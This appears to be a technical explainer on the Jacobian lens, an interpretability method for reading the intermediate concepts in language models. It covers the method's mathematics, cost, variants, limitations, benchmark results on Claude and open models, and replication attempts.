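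According to Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the way the model uses the concept in that prompt. In the question about the animal that spins webs, strengthening "spider" in the middle layers should raise the score of "8", since the model uses the concept to look up the number of legs. In most other texts, the same change should make the model more likely to write "spider" later. Few texts involve counting legs, so the average Jacobian should mostly keep the link from the vector to the word "spider".

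Later positions matter because a model often prepares information before using it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves many facts about the player, including basketball and Chicago, before the text indicates which will be relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan" but a plausible later one, so a lens based only on the next token gives this fact little weight. Derivatives of later outputs can detect it.

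The argument for averaging has a mathematical form in Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in the residual stream, they show that

$$\|J v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the final vectors. The other two factors, both between 0 and 1, are $\rho_\tau$, the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c$, the share of the remainder that is left after averaging over contexts. The lens therefore gives more weight to directions whose effects are large, persist over many tokens and are consistent across texts. A document's topic persists over many tokens, but the type of the current word changes too quickly to do so.

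Ostrow and colleagues checked this on four open models by computing the leading directions of the average Jacobian and measuring all three factors on held-out text. In every model, these directions were more coherent than random ones, and each factor fell steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. Standard methods for finding directions along which activations vary widely or slowly gave much less orderly results.

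They also warn that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages, and their plots for the four models show clear differences between the average and the individual Jacobians. In the worked example, the mean Jacobian swaps the two coordinates exactly, although neither prompt's Jacobian does. $J_\ell$ is best treated as a summary of what the later layers tend to do across texts, which may differ from what they do on any one text.

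### How it differs from a regression

A natural alternative would be to collect pairs of middle-layer and final vectors and fit the best linear map from one to the other. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show when this would give the same result. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the present and future final vectors, treated as a function of the middle-layer vector $h$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein gives

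$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the matrix that a least-squares regression would find.

They differ in practice for two reasons. The first is that the vectors are not Gaussian. Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian argument because a few coordinates in transformer vectors take values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces error. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they found that the error was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

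The other is that the final vectors also depend on the vectors at other positions. Suppose an output copies a number from another position, and this number always happens to equal the first coordinate of $h$. A regression on $h$ would find a slope of 1 for that coordinate, but the derivative is 0, because changing $h$ while the other position stays fixed doesn't change the output. The Jacobian measures the effect of changing $h$ itself, while a regression also includes the effects of whatever is correlated with $h$.

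The invited reviewer gives a similar reason for the J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens. When a vector in the model represents basketball, the tuned lens's regression gives the best guess of the last layer's contents, including everything the later layers will work out from basketball. The Jacobian describes what the model would be slightly more likely to output if the concept were slightly stronger. Such a small change leaves the later layers' non-linear steps as they were, so the readout should stay closer to what the vector represents now. This interpretation is plausible, but the reviewer did not test it separately.

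### Earlier work on Jacobians

Gurnee and colleagues trace the idea of an average Jacobian to Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. That work concerned relations such as "plays the instrument", which connects a subject (Miles Davis) with an object (trumpet). The researchers asked whether a single linear map could replace everything the model does between recognising the subject and naming the object. If $s$ is the vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer, their map is

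$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r,$$

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The matrix $W_r$ is the average of the Jacobians from eight examples of the relation. When they computed the Jacobian for one example, they placed the other seven before it in the prompt, so that the model would know which relation they wanted. The vector $b_r$ is an average offset. The factor $\beta$, which is greater than 1, compensates for the fact that the Jacobians underestimated how far the output moves.

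Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, with more than 10,000 facts, mainly on the open model GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. For others, such as the chief executive of a company, the model often answered correctly but the linear map did not reproduce its answer. The logit lens and a linear regression on the same eight examples agreed with the model less often than the map did. They also inverted the map to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar".

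The J-lens applies the same averaging to ordinary text without choosing a relation. It has no offset, and it needs no $\beta$ because the final normalisation removes any overall scale. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) had earlier used only the mean Jacobian, which worked nearly as well as the map with the offset for relations between word forms.

The two kinds of average also tend to succeed on the same facts. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) fits a Jacobian lens on subjects in a neutral prompt that mentions no relation. The lens ranks the model's answer highly for the relations on which the maps of Hernandez and colleagues are accurate. The paper favours the explanation that some subjects readily evoke certain answers, whatever the question. If so, the J-lens should find the facts that a concept brings up by default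 more easily than those the model retrieves only when asked.

Other researchers use Jacobians for one input at a time. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, treats the non-linear parts of the computation as constants for a given input: the divisors in the normalisations, the attention weights, and the factors that switch parts of the MLPs on or off. The remaining computation is linear, and its matrices reproduce the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. An ordinary Jacobian, which does not hold these parts constant, does not reproduce it. Golden's matrices hold only for the input they came from, so he has to compute new ones for every prompt.

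Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use single-input Jacobians to find which words in a prompt influenced a prediction. They choose a direction $v$ at the output, such as the row of $W_U$ for the predicted token, and measure the influence of input token $t$ by

$$\|v^{\top} J_t\|,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to that token's input vector. When a small Llama model predicted that a person was "liberal", for example, this method attributed the prediction to the word "Columbia" in the prompt. The researchers also removed the tokens with the highest scores and measured how much the probability of the correct word fell. Over six models, their methods matched or outperformed the established ones.

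Such methods can explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. The J-lens is less accurate on individual prompts, but its fixed dictionary works on all of them.

### The algorithm

The usual tool for computing derivatives in a neural network is the backward pass, which starts from one number at the output and finds how every earlier value affects it. Liu and colleagues need only one backward pass per prediction, because they are interested in one direction $v$. The J-lens needs the whole matrix, and each pass supplies only one of its rows. For every prompt, the procedure is as follows:

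1. Run the model forward and store the residual stream at all layers and positions.
2. Choose one coordinate $i$ of the last layer's vector, and add up its values over all positions in the prompt.
3. Run a backward pass from this sum, which gives its derivatives with respect to the vectors at every layer and position.
4. Average these derivatives over the positions $t$, separately for each layer. The result is row $i$ of that layer's Jacobian for this prompt.
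5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every coordinate.

The last step is to average the matrices over all prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the model's training data.

The procedure sums the effects on later positions, whereas the definition averages them. *jacobian-lens*, the code that Anthropic released with the method, also sums them, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines the lens as the derivative of this sum. The difference is harmless if all prompts have the same length. For example, a sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$. Dividing the total effect by 128 instead of 8,256 makes the matrix 64.5 times larger, and the final normalisation removes this factor.

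The present position accounts for only 128 of the 8,256 pairs, but it can still matter a lot because the Jacobians differ greatly in size. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of each one in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs lie on or near the diagonal, where $t'$ is close to $t$. Others share one position that influences many later ones, or one that takes in information from many earlier ones. The lens is nominally an average over all future positions, but it therefore reflects mainly the next few tokens and a small number of important positions.

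### What it costs

The number of backward passes per prompt equals the width of the residual stream. For a model 2,560 numbers wide, such as Gemma 4 E4B, the full recipe takes 2.56 million passes. In practice, many of these run in parallel. Each pass covers all layers, so fitting the lens for the earliest layer also fits it for the later ones without extra passes.

*Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* contains measurements for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and a width of 1,024. One prompt took about 22 seconds on a single mid-range data-center GPU, so 1,000 prompts would take six to seven hours. The sampling error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, and it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20. Layer 4 would therefore need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy as layer 20.

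The method also runs on very large models. The *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a lens for a model with about 950 billion parameters. Fitting it on 250 prompts took 18.6 hours on two eight-GPU machines. The reviewer's team fitted a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on only four prompts, in about an hour on one such machine, and it appeared to do reasonably well in their tests.

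Once the matrices have been computed, reading a vector takes little more computation than with the logit lens. On GPT-2 medium, multiplying by $J_\ell$ adds only about 2%, because scoring more than 50,000 vocabulary tokens takes far more arithmetic. Reading the whole vocabulary at every layer for every new token would still take about four times as much computation as running the model. The engineer estimates that reading only 1,000 chosen tokens at five layers, with their directions computed in advance, would take less than 2% of the computation needed to run the model.

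### Variants of the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues varied how they computed the Jacobian lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each version, they measured how high the lens ranked known intermediate concepts and how much the model's output changed when they removed a concept's token direction.

The first choice is which layer to take derivatives of. The definition uses the final layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the penultimate one. Including the final layer sometimes put more meaningless tokens into the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. Targeting the penultimate layer was also slightly better for finding intermediate concepts.

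Another choice is whether to let the attention weights vary. Changing a vector can alter both the information that attention moves to later positions and which positions attention draws on. In one variant, the researchers held the attention weights fixed, so that only the first effect counted. Removing this variant's token directions sometimes changed the model's output more than removing those computed with varying weights.

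They also computed lenses from the present position alone and from later positions alone. The version restricted to the present position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so the invited reviewer concludes that later positions account for most of the J-lens's advantage. Gurnee and colleagues report, though, that this version is visibly better than the logit lens in earlier layers. In the tests, a concept counts as found if it appears at any layer, so they may miss this gain when the logit lens shows the concept at a later layer.

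Yan and colleagues got a somewhat different result with Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The full lens averaged 18.7 such combinations, a lens computed from present positions alone averaged 17.1, and one computed without them averaged 15.0. On this model and measure, both parts contribute and neither can replace the other. Because the two studies used different models and scoring, it is still unclear how much of the benefit comes from including later positions.

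Some Jacobians are much larger than the rest and could dominate a mean, so Gurnee and colleagues also tried the median, which made little difference on Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions followed by punctuation, brought no meaningful improvement either.

The most useful result for other researchers is that the J-lens works with few prompts. With only 10, it did better than the logit lens and the tuned lens on Sonnet 4.5, and going up to 1,000 brought modest gains. Anthropic describes about 100 prompts as usable in its code documentation. Based on the same results, the reviewer judged even a single prompt "pretty respectable".

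The good results from a single prompt are consistent with the case for averaging, because a lens from one prompt of 128 tokens is already an average over 8,256 pairs of positions. This averaging removes much of what is specific to any one pair. The lens still depends on the subject and style of that one text, and additional prompts dilute this dependence.

### What a first-order average cannot capture

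The J-lens replaces the later layers with their first derivatives, then averages these derivatives over contexts. Either simplification can lose information that the model uses.

A first derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs $x - 1$ when its input $x$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. At $x = 0.5$ its derivative is 0, so the Jacobian shows no effect, although raising $x$ to 2 would produce an output of 1.

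Combinations of features cause a similar problem. Let $x$ and $y$ each be 1 when a particular feature is present and 0 otherwise, and let a later layer compute $xy$, which is 1 only when both features are present. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $y$. If $y$ is 1 in one context out of 100, the average derivative is 0.01, even though $x$ has its full effect in that context. This is partly an advantage, because the lens should not show "spider" when the model has represented "animal" and "spins webs" but has not yet combined them. But it also means the lens can barely detect a concept that the model stores only as a combination.

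Averaging causes a different kind of loss, because effects with opposite signs cancel. If the upper-right entry in the second Jacobian of the worked example were −2 instead of 0, the mean of that entry would be 0. The second coordinate would then strongly affect "legs" in both prompts, but the lens would show it having no effect on "legs". In the terms of Ostrow and colleagues, the average size of the effect would be 2 and its coherence across contexts 0. They give the instruction "today is opposite day" as an example of a context that could cause such a reversal. More prompts would not help, because the cancellation comes from averaging itself. One would have to group similar Jacobians and average each group separately.

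A third limitation follows from taking derivatives in every direction of the residual stream. The vectors a model produces occupy only a small part of that space, and *How to track your tangent space* separates derivatives along this part from derivatives that lead out of it. When the researchers kept only the derivatives along it, much of the signal cancelled in the middle and late layers, and the lens became substantially worse. Some of the J-lens's success therefore depends on how the model responds to vectors it would not normally produce.

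The error from linearising the model is largest in the early layers, where the most computation still lies ahead. Yan and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-8B, and it could explain why Gurnee and colleagues found noisy readouts in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Another possible explanation is that these layers do not yet hold concepts that the model could put into words. The average Jacobian alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

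## How well the Jacobian lens finds concepts the model does not say

To test whether a lens shows the steps of a computation, researchers need prompts whose steps they already know. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts and ran the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on each set. In every prompt, the model has to work out a concept that appears neither in the text nor as its next token. *How to track your tangent space*, which reuses the sets, describes what each one tests:

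- Multihop prompts are two-step factual questions, like the one about the animal that spins webs, and the target is the unstated link.
- Order-of-operations prompts are arithmetic problems, and the target is an intermediate result.
- Multilingual prompts mix languages, and the targets are the language the model should answer in and the concepts it is translating.
- Poetry prompts are unfinished rhyming couplets, and the target is a suitable rhyme word.
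- Typo prompts contain a misspelled word, and the target is the correct one.
- Association prompts suggest something abstract, such as an emotion or a genre, without naming it.

For each prompt, Gurnee and colleagues also chose in advance the token position at which to read the vector.

### The score

A lens ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues count a target as recovered at $k$ if its best rank at any layer is $k$ or better. Pass@$k$ is the fraction of targets recovered at $k$.

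Suppose four targets have best ranks of 1, 2, 10 and 300. Then pass@1 is 0.25, pass@2 is 0.5, and pass@10 is 0.75. Pass@100 is also 0.75, because the last target never reaches the top 100.

To get a single number for each lens, they plot pass@$k$ against the logarithm of $k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the target first scores 1. If the curve covers every $k$ from 1 to $K$, and $r_i$ is the best rank of target $i$ out of $N$, the area is

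$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\log r_i}{\log K}\right).$$

With $K = 100$, the four targets contribute 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0, so the score is about 0.59. Because of the logarithm, halving a rank always adds the same amount, so moving a target from rank 20 to rank 10 adds as much as moving it from 2 to 1.

### Results on the six sets

The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on the multihop and association sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. The chosen position in those two sets is a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept, so a lens that favours the next token is unlikely to show it.

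As in the comparison of J-lens variants, a lens does not score higher for showing a concept earlier or in more layers, which is probably part of the reason the margin on multihop questions is small.

The test is also easier than using the lens on an unfamiliar prompt, because a hit at any layer counts. Gurnee and colleagues generally read 25 evenly spaced layers, so up to 250 different tokens can appear in the top ten of at least one layer. Someone who doesn't already know the answer has to pick the right word out of all those candidates, and pass@$k$ does not measure how hard that is. Luck can explain only a few of the hits, because in a vocabulary as large as Gemma 4 E4B's, random rankings would put a given token among those 250 about once in 1,000 prompts.

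It also does not count false alarms, where a lens shows a concept that the model is not using. The copying experiment with citrus fruits, which Gurnee and colleagues repeated with other targets and models, gives some information about false alarms. Without the instruction to concentrate on something, the target almost never reached the top of a readout. With the instruction, it did so in a substantial fraction of trials, and larger models generally did better. However, merely mentioning the target in the prompt was enough to bring it to the top in most trials. The readout therefore cannot distinguish well between a concept that the model is working on and one that it has just read. This matters less in the six sets, since the targets do not appear in the prompts.

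Gurnee and colleagues also chose only single-token targets. This is reasonable for comparing lenses that can only output single tokens, but it means the scores don't measure how well the lenses find concepts that take more than one token, such as "photosynthesis" or "black hole". The J-lens does much worse on such concepts.

The multilingual results may depend on the text used to fit the lens. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fitted J-lenses for the open model Ministral-3-8B on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same vectors. The top token differed between the two lenses on 64 to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, but it differed on only 1 to 10% when both lenses were fitted on different samples of the same language. An English word in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concept in English.

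### The same test on small open models

*How to track your tangent space* ran the J-lens on the six sets in three open models and reports the pass@$k$ values themselves. The averages over the sets were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Even in the best case, the lens missed four in ten targets with ten guesses per layer. The researchers read only five or six layers of each model, so the lens had fewer chances to find each target than it had on Sonnet 4.5. The smallest model had the best results, so size alone does not determine how readable a model is.

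Results also varied a good deal between sets. The median of the targets' best ranks, averaged over the six sets, was 24 for Llama and 462 for Qwen. So in at least one set, a typical target in Qwen was hundreds of places down the list even at its best, far too low for anyone to notice it without knowing what to look for.

### Readouts from layer to layer

A user of the lens sees a sequence of words, which the scores don't show. Gurnee and colleagues give layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth, so layer 50 is halfway through. On the question whose intermediate step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red", the J-lens gave "color", the kind of answer required, soon after layer 38, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" almost throughout.

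Other prompts show the same difference. When Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently, both the J-lens and the logit lens gave "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers. The difference was greatest on the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and a face drawn in keyboard characters. The J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts for each, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. On the protein, the tuned lens just predicted the next letter of the sequence.

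The clearest example of a multi-step computation comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The usual way to solve this is to compute 21, then 42, then 49. All three numbers were absent from the J-lens readouts for about the first third of the layers. They then rose in rank together until about layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

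Gurnee and colleagues checked this timing with an intervention that did not use the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, did the same for prompts in which it was another number, and added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at one layer. The model then gave the final answer that follows from the other number, but only when they made the change around layer 71. The same kind of change worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. So the lens had shown each number at about the depth where the model was using it. This is strong evidence, but for only one type of problem, and the research on four-link questions described earlier found that steps can also become readable out of order.

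The J-lens improves on the logit lens more in some models than in others. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times. One of them, writing about a sport without naming it, described a boot "connecting with a sphere". At a middle layer, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave only fragments of punctuation, at about 0.001. In another looped model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already gave the right word at every point, though weakly, and the J-lens made it stand out more. Huginn's vectors seem to stay close to the output's coordinates throughout, so the J-lens has little to correct.

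### Three bands of layers

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readouts are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract concepts that often persist over many tokens, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues used several measurements to locate the boundaries between these layer ranges. They call the middle range the workspace, after a neuroscientific theory in which the brain makes conscious information available to many of its processes at once.

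One measure is next-token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's most likely next token is among the lens's top few tokens. It is near zero in most of the early layers, rises slightly around layer 38, climbs slowly through the middle band, and jumps in the last few layers, marking the band's upper boundary.

Another measure is excess kurtosis, which shows how far the extreme values in a set of numbers stand out from the rest. It is 0 for a bell-shaped distribution and about 995 if one token in 1,000 scores 1 and all the others score 0. A high value means a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest, while a value near 0 is expected from noise. In Sonnet 4.5, the kurtosis is near 0 for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again at the end.

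To measure persistence, the researchers checked how often the top token at one position was also the top token a few positions later, and compared this with the same readouts in shuffled order. In the early layers, this happened about as often as chance. Persistence rose sharply at the start of the middle band and fell back towards chance at the end, where each readout is about a different next token. A prediction such as "edly" is useful only in the middle of "crookedly", so it persists less than a topic such as "citrus", which can remain relevant for a whole sentence.

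Finally, Gurnee and colleagues calculated what fraction of the residual stream's dimensions accounts for most of the variation among the token directions. In the early layers the fraction was small, which limits what the lens can detect. If all the token directions lay in one plane, for example, every score would depend on just two numbers, and the rest of the vector would have no effect. Around layer 38 the directions spread out to cover most of the residual stream, and they spread a little further in the last layers, where the average Jacobian approaches the identity.

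The researchers found the same division when they calculated how similar every pair of token directions was within each layer, then compared these patterns across layers. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one. In some models the transitions are more gradual, and reading only 25 layers makes them look sharper than they are.

The upper boundary is partly a matter of judgement. Gurnee and colleagues set it after looking at the measurements, without first defining what separates an intermediate concept from a prediction. Next-token predictions also sometimes appear in the middle band. All these measurements rely on the J-lens, so we cannot tell from them whether the early noise comes from the lens or from the model. The figures of 38% and 92% are best used as a guide to which layers of Sonnet 4.5 to read, and other models need their own measurements.

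### Why it predicts the next token badly

At most depths, the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting what the model will write next. Its readouts are further from the model's output distribution than even those of the logit lens, which makes no correction. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a lens that shows "Mars" in a middle layer cannot also predict well that the model will write "red".

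A lens that gave random words would also predict badly, so poor prediction is evidence for the J-lens only because the J-lens also recovers more of the known concepts and its directions have larger effects when researchers intervene on them.

*How to track your tangent space* tests this trade-off more directly in an experiment that replaces the average Jacobian with the exact one for each prompt. The lens then predicted the output much better, and its KL divergence from the model's distribution fell from 10.4 to 6.8 in Qwen and from 7.3 to 4.1 in OLMo. Across the six sets, the share of targets in first place rose from 20 to 30% in Qwen and from 20 to 29% in OLMo, but the share in the top ten hardly changed in Qwen and fell from 51 to 39% in OLMo. Better prediction of the output therefore doesn't guarantee better recovery of the targets, though the two don't always conflict.

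### Where the three lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how often two lenses gave the same top token and how closely their directions for the same token aligned. They measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Up to about layer 33, no two lenses agreed on the top token, even though the directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens had a cosine of about 0.9. The cosine leaves out the tuned lens's bias term $b_\ell$, a vector that is the same for every input and, as explained earlier, causes nearly all of the difference between these two lenses at these depths. The J-lens's directions were nearly at right angles to those of both other lenses because they occupy so few dimensions at these depths.

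Between layers 38 and 58, the cosine between the J-lens and the logit lens rose from near 0 to about 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely matched. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is wide enough for the two lenses to give different readouts. In these layers the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses.

From about layer 62, the logit lens also begins to show useful concepts, and its readouts become steadily more like those of the J-lens, while the tuned lens still differs from both. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token. The logit lens is therefore a fair substitute in the later part of the middle band for users with limited computing power, and computing Jacobians is useful mainly for earlier layers.

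## Noisy readouts, failed replications and corrected versions of the lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues write that the J-lens captures the model's unspoken concepts only approximately and in part. Some of its readouts make no sense. In the early layers of open models, the top tokens include half of the Chinese word for "awkward", rows of asterisks, and fragments such as "euw", "tav" and "zinho".

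Odd tokens in a readout can still be meaningful. *JLence*, a reproduction of the method on four open models, found rows of underscores in the readouts for a factual question, which its developer interprets as the blanks in exam questions. But in roughly the first third of the layers, nearly everything looks like noise, either because these layers do not yet contain anything the model could put into words or because the lens cannot read it. For example, if "spider" is missing from an early layer's readout, the model may not have identified the animal yet, or it may have done so in a form the lens cannot read.

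### Tests on open models

The independent GPT-2 implementation mentioned earlier failed to replicate the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. The tester fitted the J-lens to the 12-layer GPT-2 on 30 sequences of text, then compared the median rank that each lens gave to the model's own top choice for the next token, using 60 new prompts at 11 layers. The logit lens did better at every layer, with median ranks between 1 and 43. The J-lens's median ranks were in the thousands in the early layers and fell to about 5 to 38 only in the last two.

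A second measure tested the lenses on the next five tokens, which should suit the J-lens because it averages over later positions. At layer 9, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats (a unit of log-probability) at every distance, so it typically gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower.

The tester checked for mistakes and found none. The computed derivatives matched the effects of actual small changes to within one part in a million. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, by a single rank.

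These results conflict with those of Gurnee and colleagues less than they seem to. The first measure is next-token prediction, at which the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. The second heavily penalizes a lens for giving a high probability to a word that doesn't come soon, which a lens for unspoken concepts should often do. Neither measure shows whether the J-lens finds a concept the model never writes, like "spider". Still, the GPT-2 results don't support the claim that the correction makes early layers readable.

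*JLence* had more success with two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2. The prompt asked for the capital of the country that is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the measure was the rank of "Paris" in the whole vocabulary, where 0 is first place:

| Model | Rank in the J-lens | Rank in the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 in the middle, until about layer 22 |
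| Qwen2.5 7B | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 in the middle, until about layer 22 |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 in the middle, until about layer 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 in the middle, until layer 31 |

In the smallest Qwen model, "France" reached rank 1 at layer 6, just before "Paris" came near the top. In the largest Gemma model, "France" stayed at ranks 1 to 3 from layer 25 to layer 40, right behind "Paris". These ranks suggest a two-step computation, but they come from only one prompt. The Eiffel Tower is also in Paris, so "Paris" could appear in the middle layers by simple association, even if the model hadn't worked out the country. A question about the capital of the country where sushi originated would be a better test, because sushi suggests Tokyo much less strongly.

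One result from Claude did not carry over to these models. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5, the model named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. In the Qwen models and the larger Gemma model, the same swap changed both the answer and the continuation, which was in fluent French. The developer of *JLence* suspects that only much larger models separate naming a language from writing in it, and notes that Gurnee and colleagues also used a more elaborate procedure to select the active token directions.

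### Why the results differ

Model size is at most part of the explanation. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens at predicting the next token in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens's top token at layer 19 agreed with the model's own choice 11% of the time, compared with 3% for the logit lens. But GPT-2 medium was no better than the smaller GPT-2, and its gap on later tokens grew with distance. The smallest of the three open models in the previous section's table also had the best scores. One user who compared the two lenses reported that the J-lens helps on some architectures and makes no difference on others, regardless of size.

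Fitting the lens on too few prompts is a weaker explanation. Using five times as much text did not help on GPT-2, and on Sonnet 4.5 the lens already worked with 10 prompts. Elie measures this more directly in *J-space, open models*, using experiments that an AI agent ran almost autonomously. The measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the token directions within each of two sets relate to one another and equals 1 if the two patterns are identical. Two independent fits of the same model score about 0.997, while two different models score about 0.5 to 0.7. Sequence length also matters little. When Elie recomputed the directions for two models on 4,096-token sequences, they correlated at 0.996 and 0.987 with those from the standard fit on 128-token sequences.

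Close agreement between two fits shows that random error is small, but both fits could still share an error. If certain positions give misleading derivatives in every text, averaging over more text won't remove the distortion. This seems to be what happens in GPT-2. When the tester left out the first 32 positions of each sequence, the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, although the logit lens still won at every layer. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first few positions had made no meaningful difference, so Claude does not appear to have this problem.

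Another objection is that a lens can be counted as correct merely because the right answer is a common word. GPT-2's final steps add a constant to each token's score, whatever the input, and over a sample of 300,000 tokens these constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. A lens that has extracted nothing from the vector will therefore still rank commas and common words highly.

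The tester ran into this problem after keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the average Jacobian and setting the rest to zero. The J-lens then won at 7 of 11 layers, but only nine different tokens came first across all 60 prompts, and all of them were generic filler.

When the tester subtracted the constants, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random order would have done better than the J-lens at that layer. The logit lens still did better than the J-lens at every layer, so token frequency improves both lenses' scores but doesn't explain the gap between them. Qwen and Gemma normalise their vectors without adding a constant, so the objection doesn't apply to them in this form.

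The best explanation for the GPT-2 result is that the model's coordinates hardly change from layer to layer. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, as it does on the looped model Huginn-0125, so the average Jacobian has little to correct. That would explain similar scores for the two lenses, but the J-lens scored much worse. The rest of the gap probably comes from the measures, which favour next-token prediction, and from the misleading positions included in the average.

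### Neurons that write in the same coordinates

Recent work suggests that coordinates may change less in other models as well. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each belonging to one of its units, called neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them.

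They also read the vectors with the J-lens. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model adds "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. These readings could not establish the result alone, because the lens has its own matrix for each layer and might hide a change of coordinates. The experiments that moved outputs between layers don't have this weakness.

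The J-lens is meant to correct for changes in coordinates, and it beats the logit lens in the middle of many models. This is puzzling if most layers share their coordinates, as Shone and Dunlap found. One possibility is that the middle layers share coordinates with each other but not with the output, and that the last few layers translate between the two. This would be consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding, which covers most layers but not all.

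The other possibility is that the average Jacobian mainly changes the strength of different components. Suppose the output directions are (1, 0) for a comma and (0, 1) for "spider", and the middle-layer vector is (3, 1). The logit lens ranks the comma first. If the later layers shrink the first coordinate to a fifth and double the second, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

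and the J-lens ranks "spider" first, although each coordinate means the same thing before and after.

The cosines from Sonnet 4.5 in the previous section cannot show whether the coordinates change, because unequal stretching alone can produce similar values. In this example, a third token with the output direction (1, 1) would have the J-lens direction (0.2, 2). The cosine between these directions is 0.77, close to the 0.7 that Gurnee and colleagues measured between the J-lens and the logit lens in the middle of the model.

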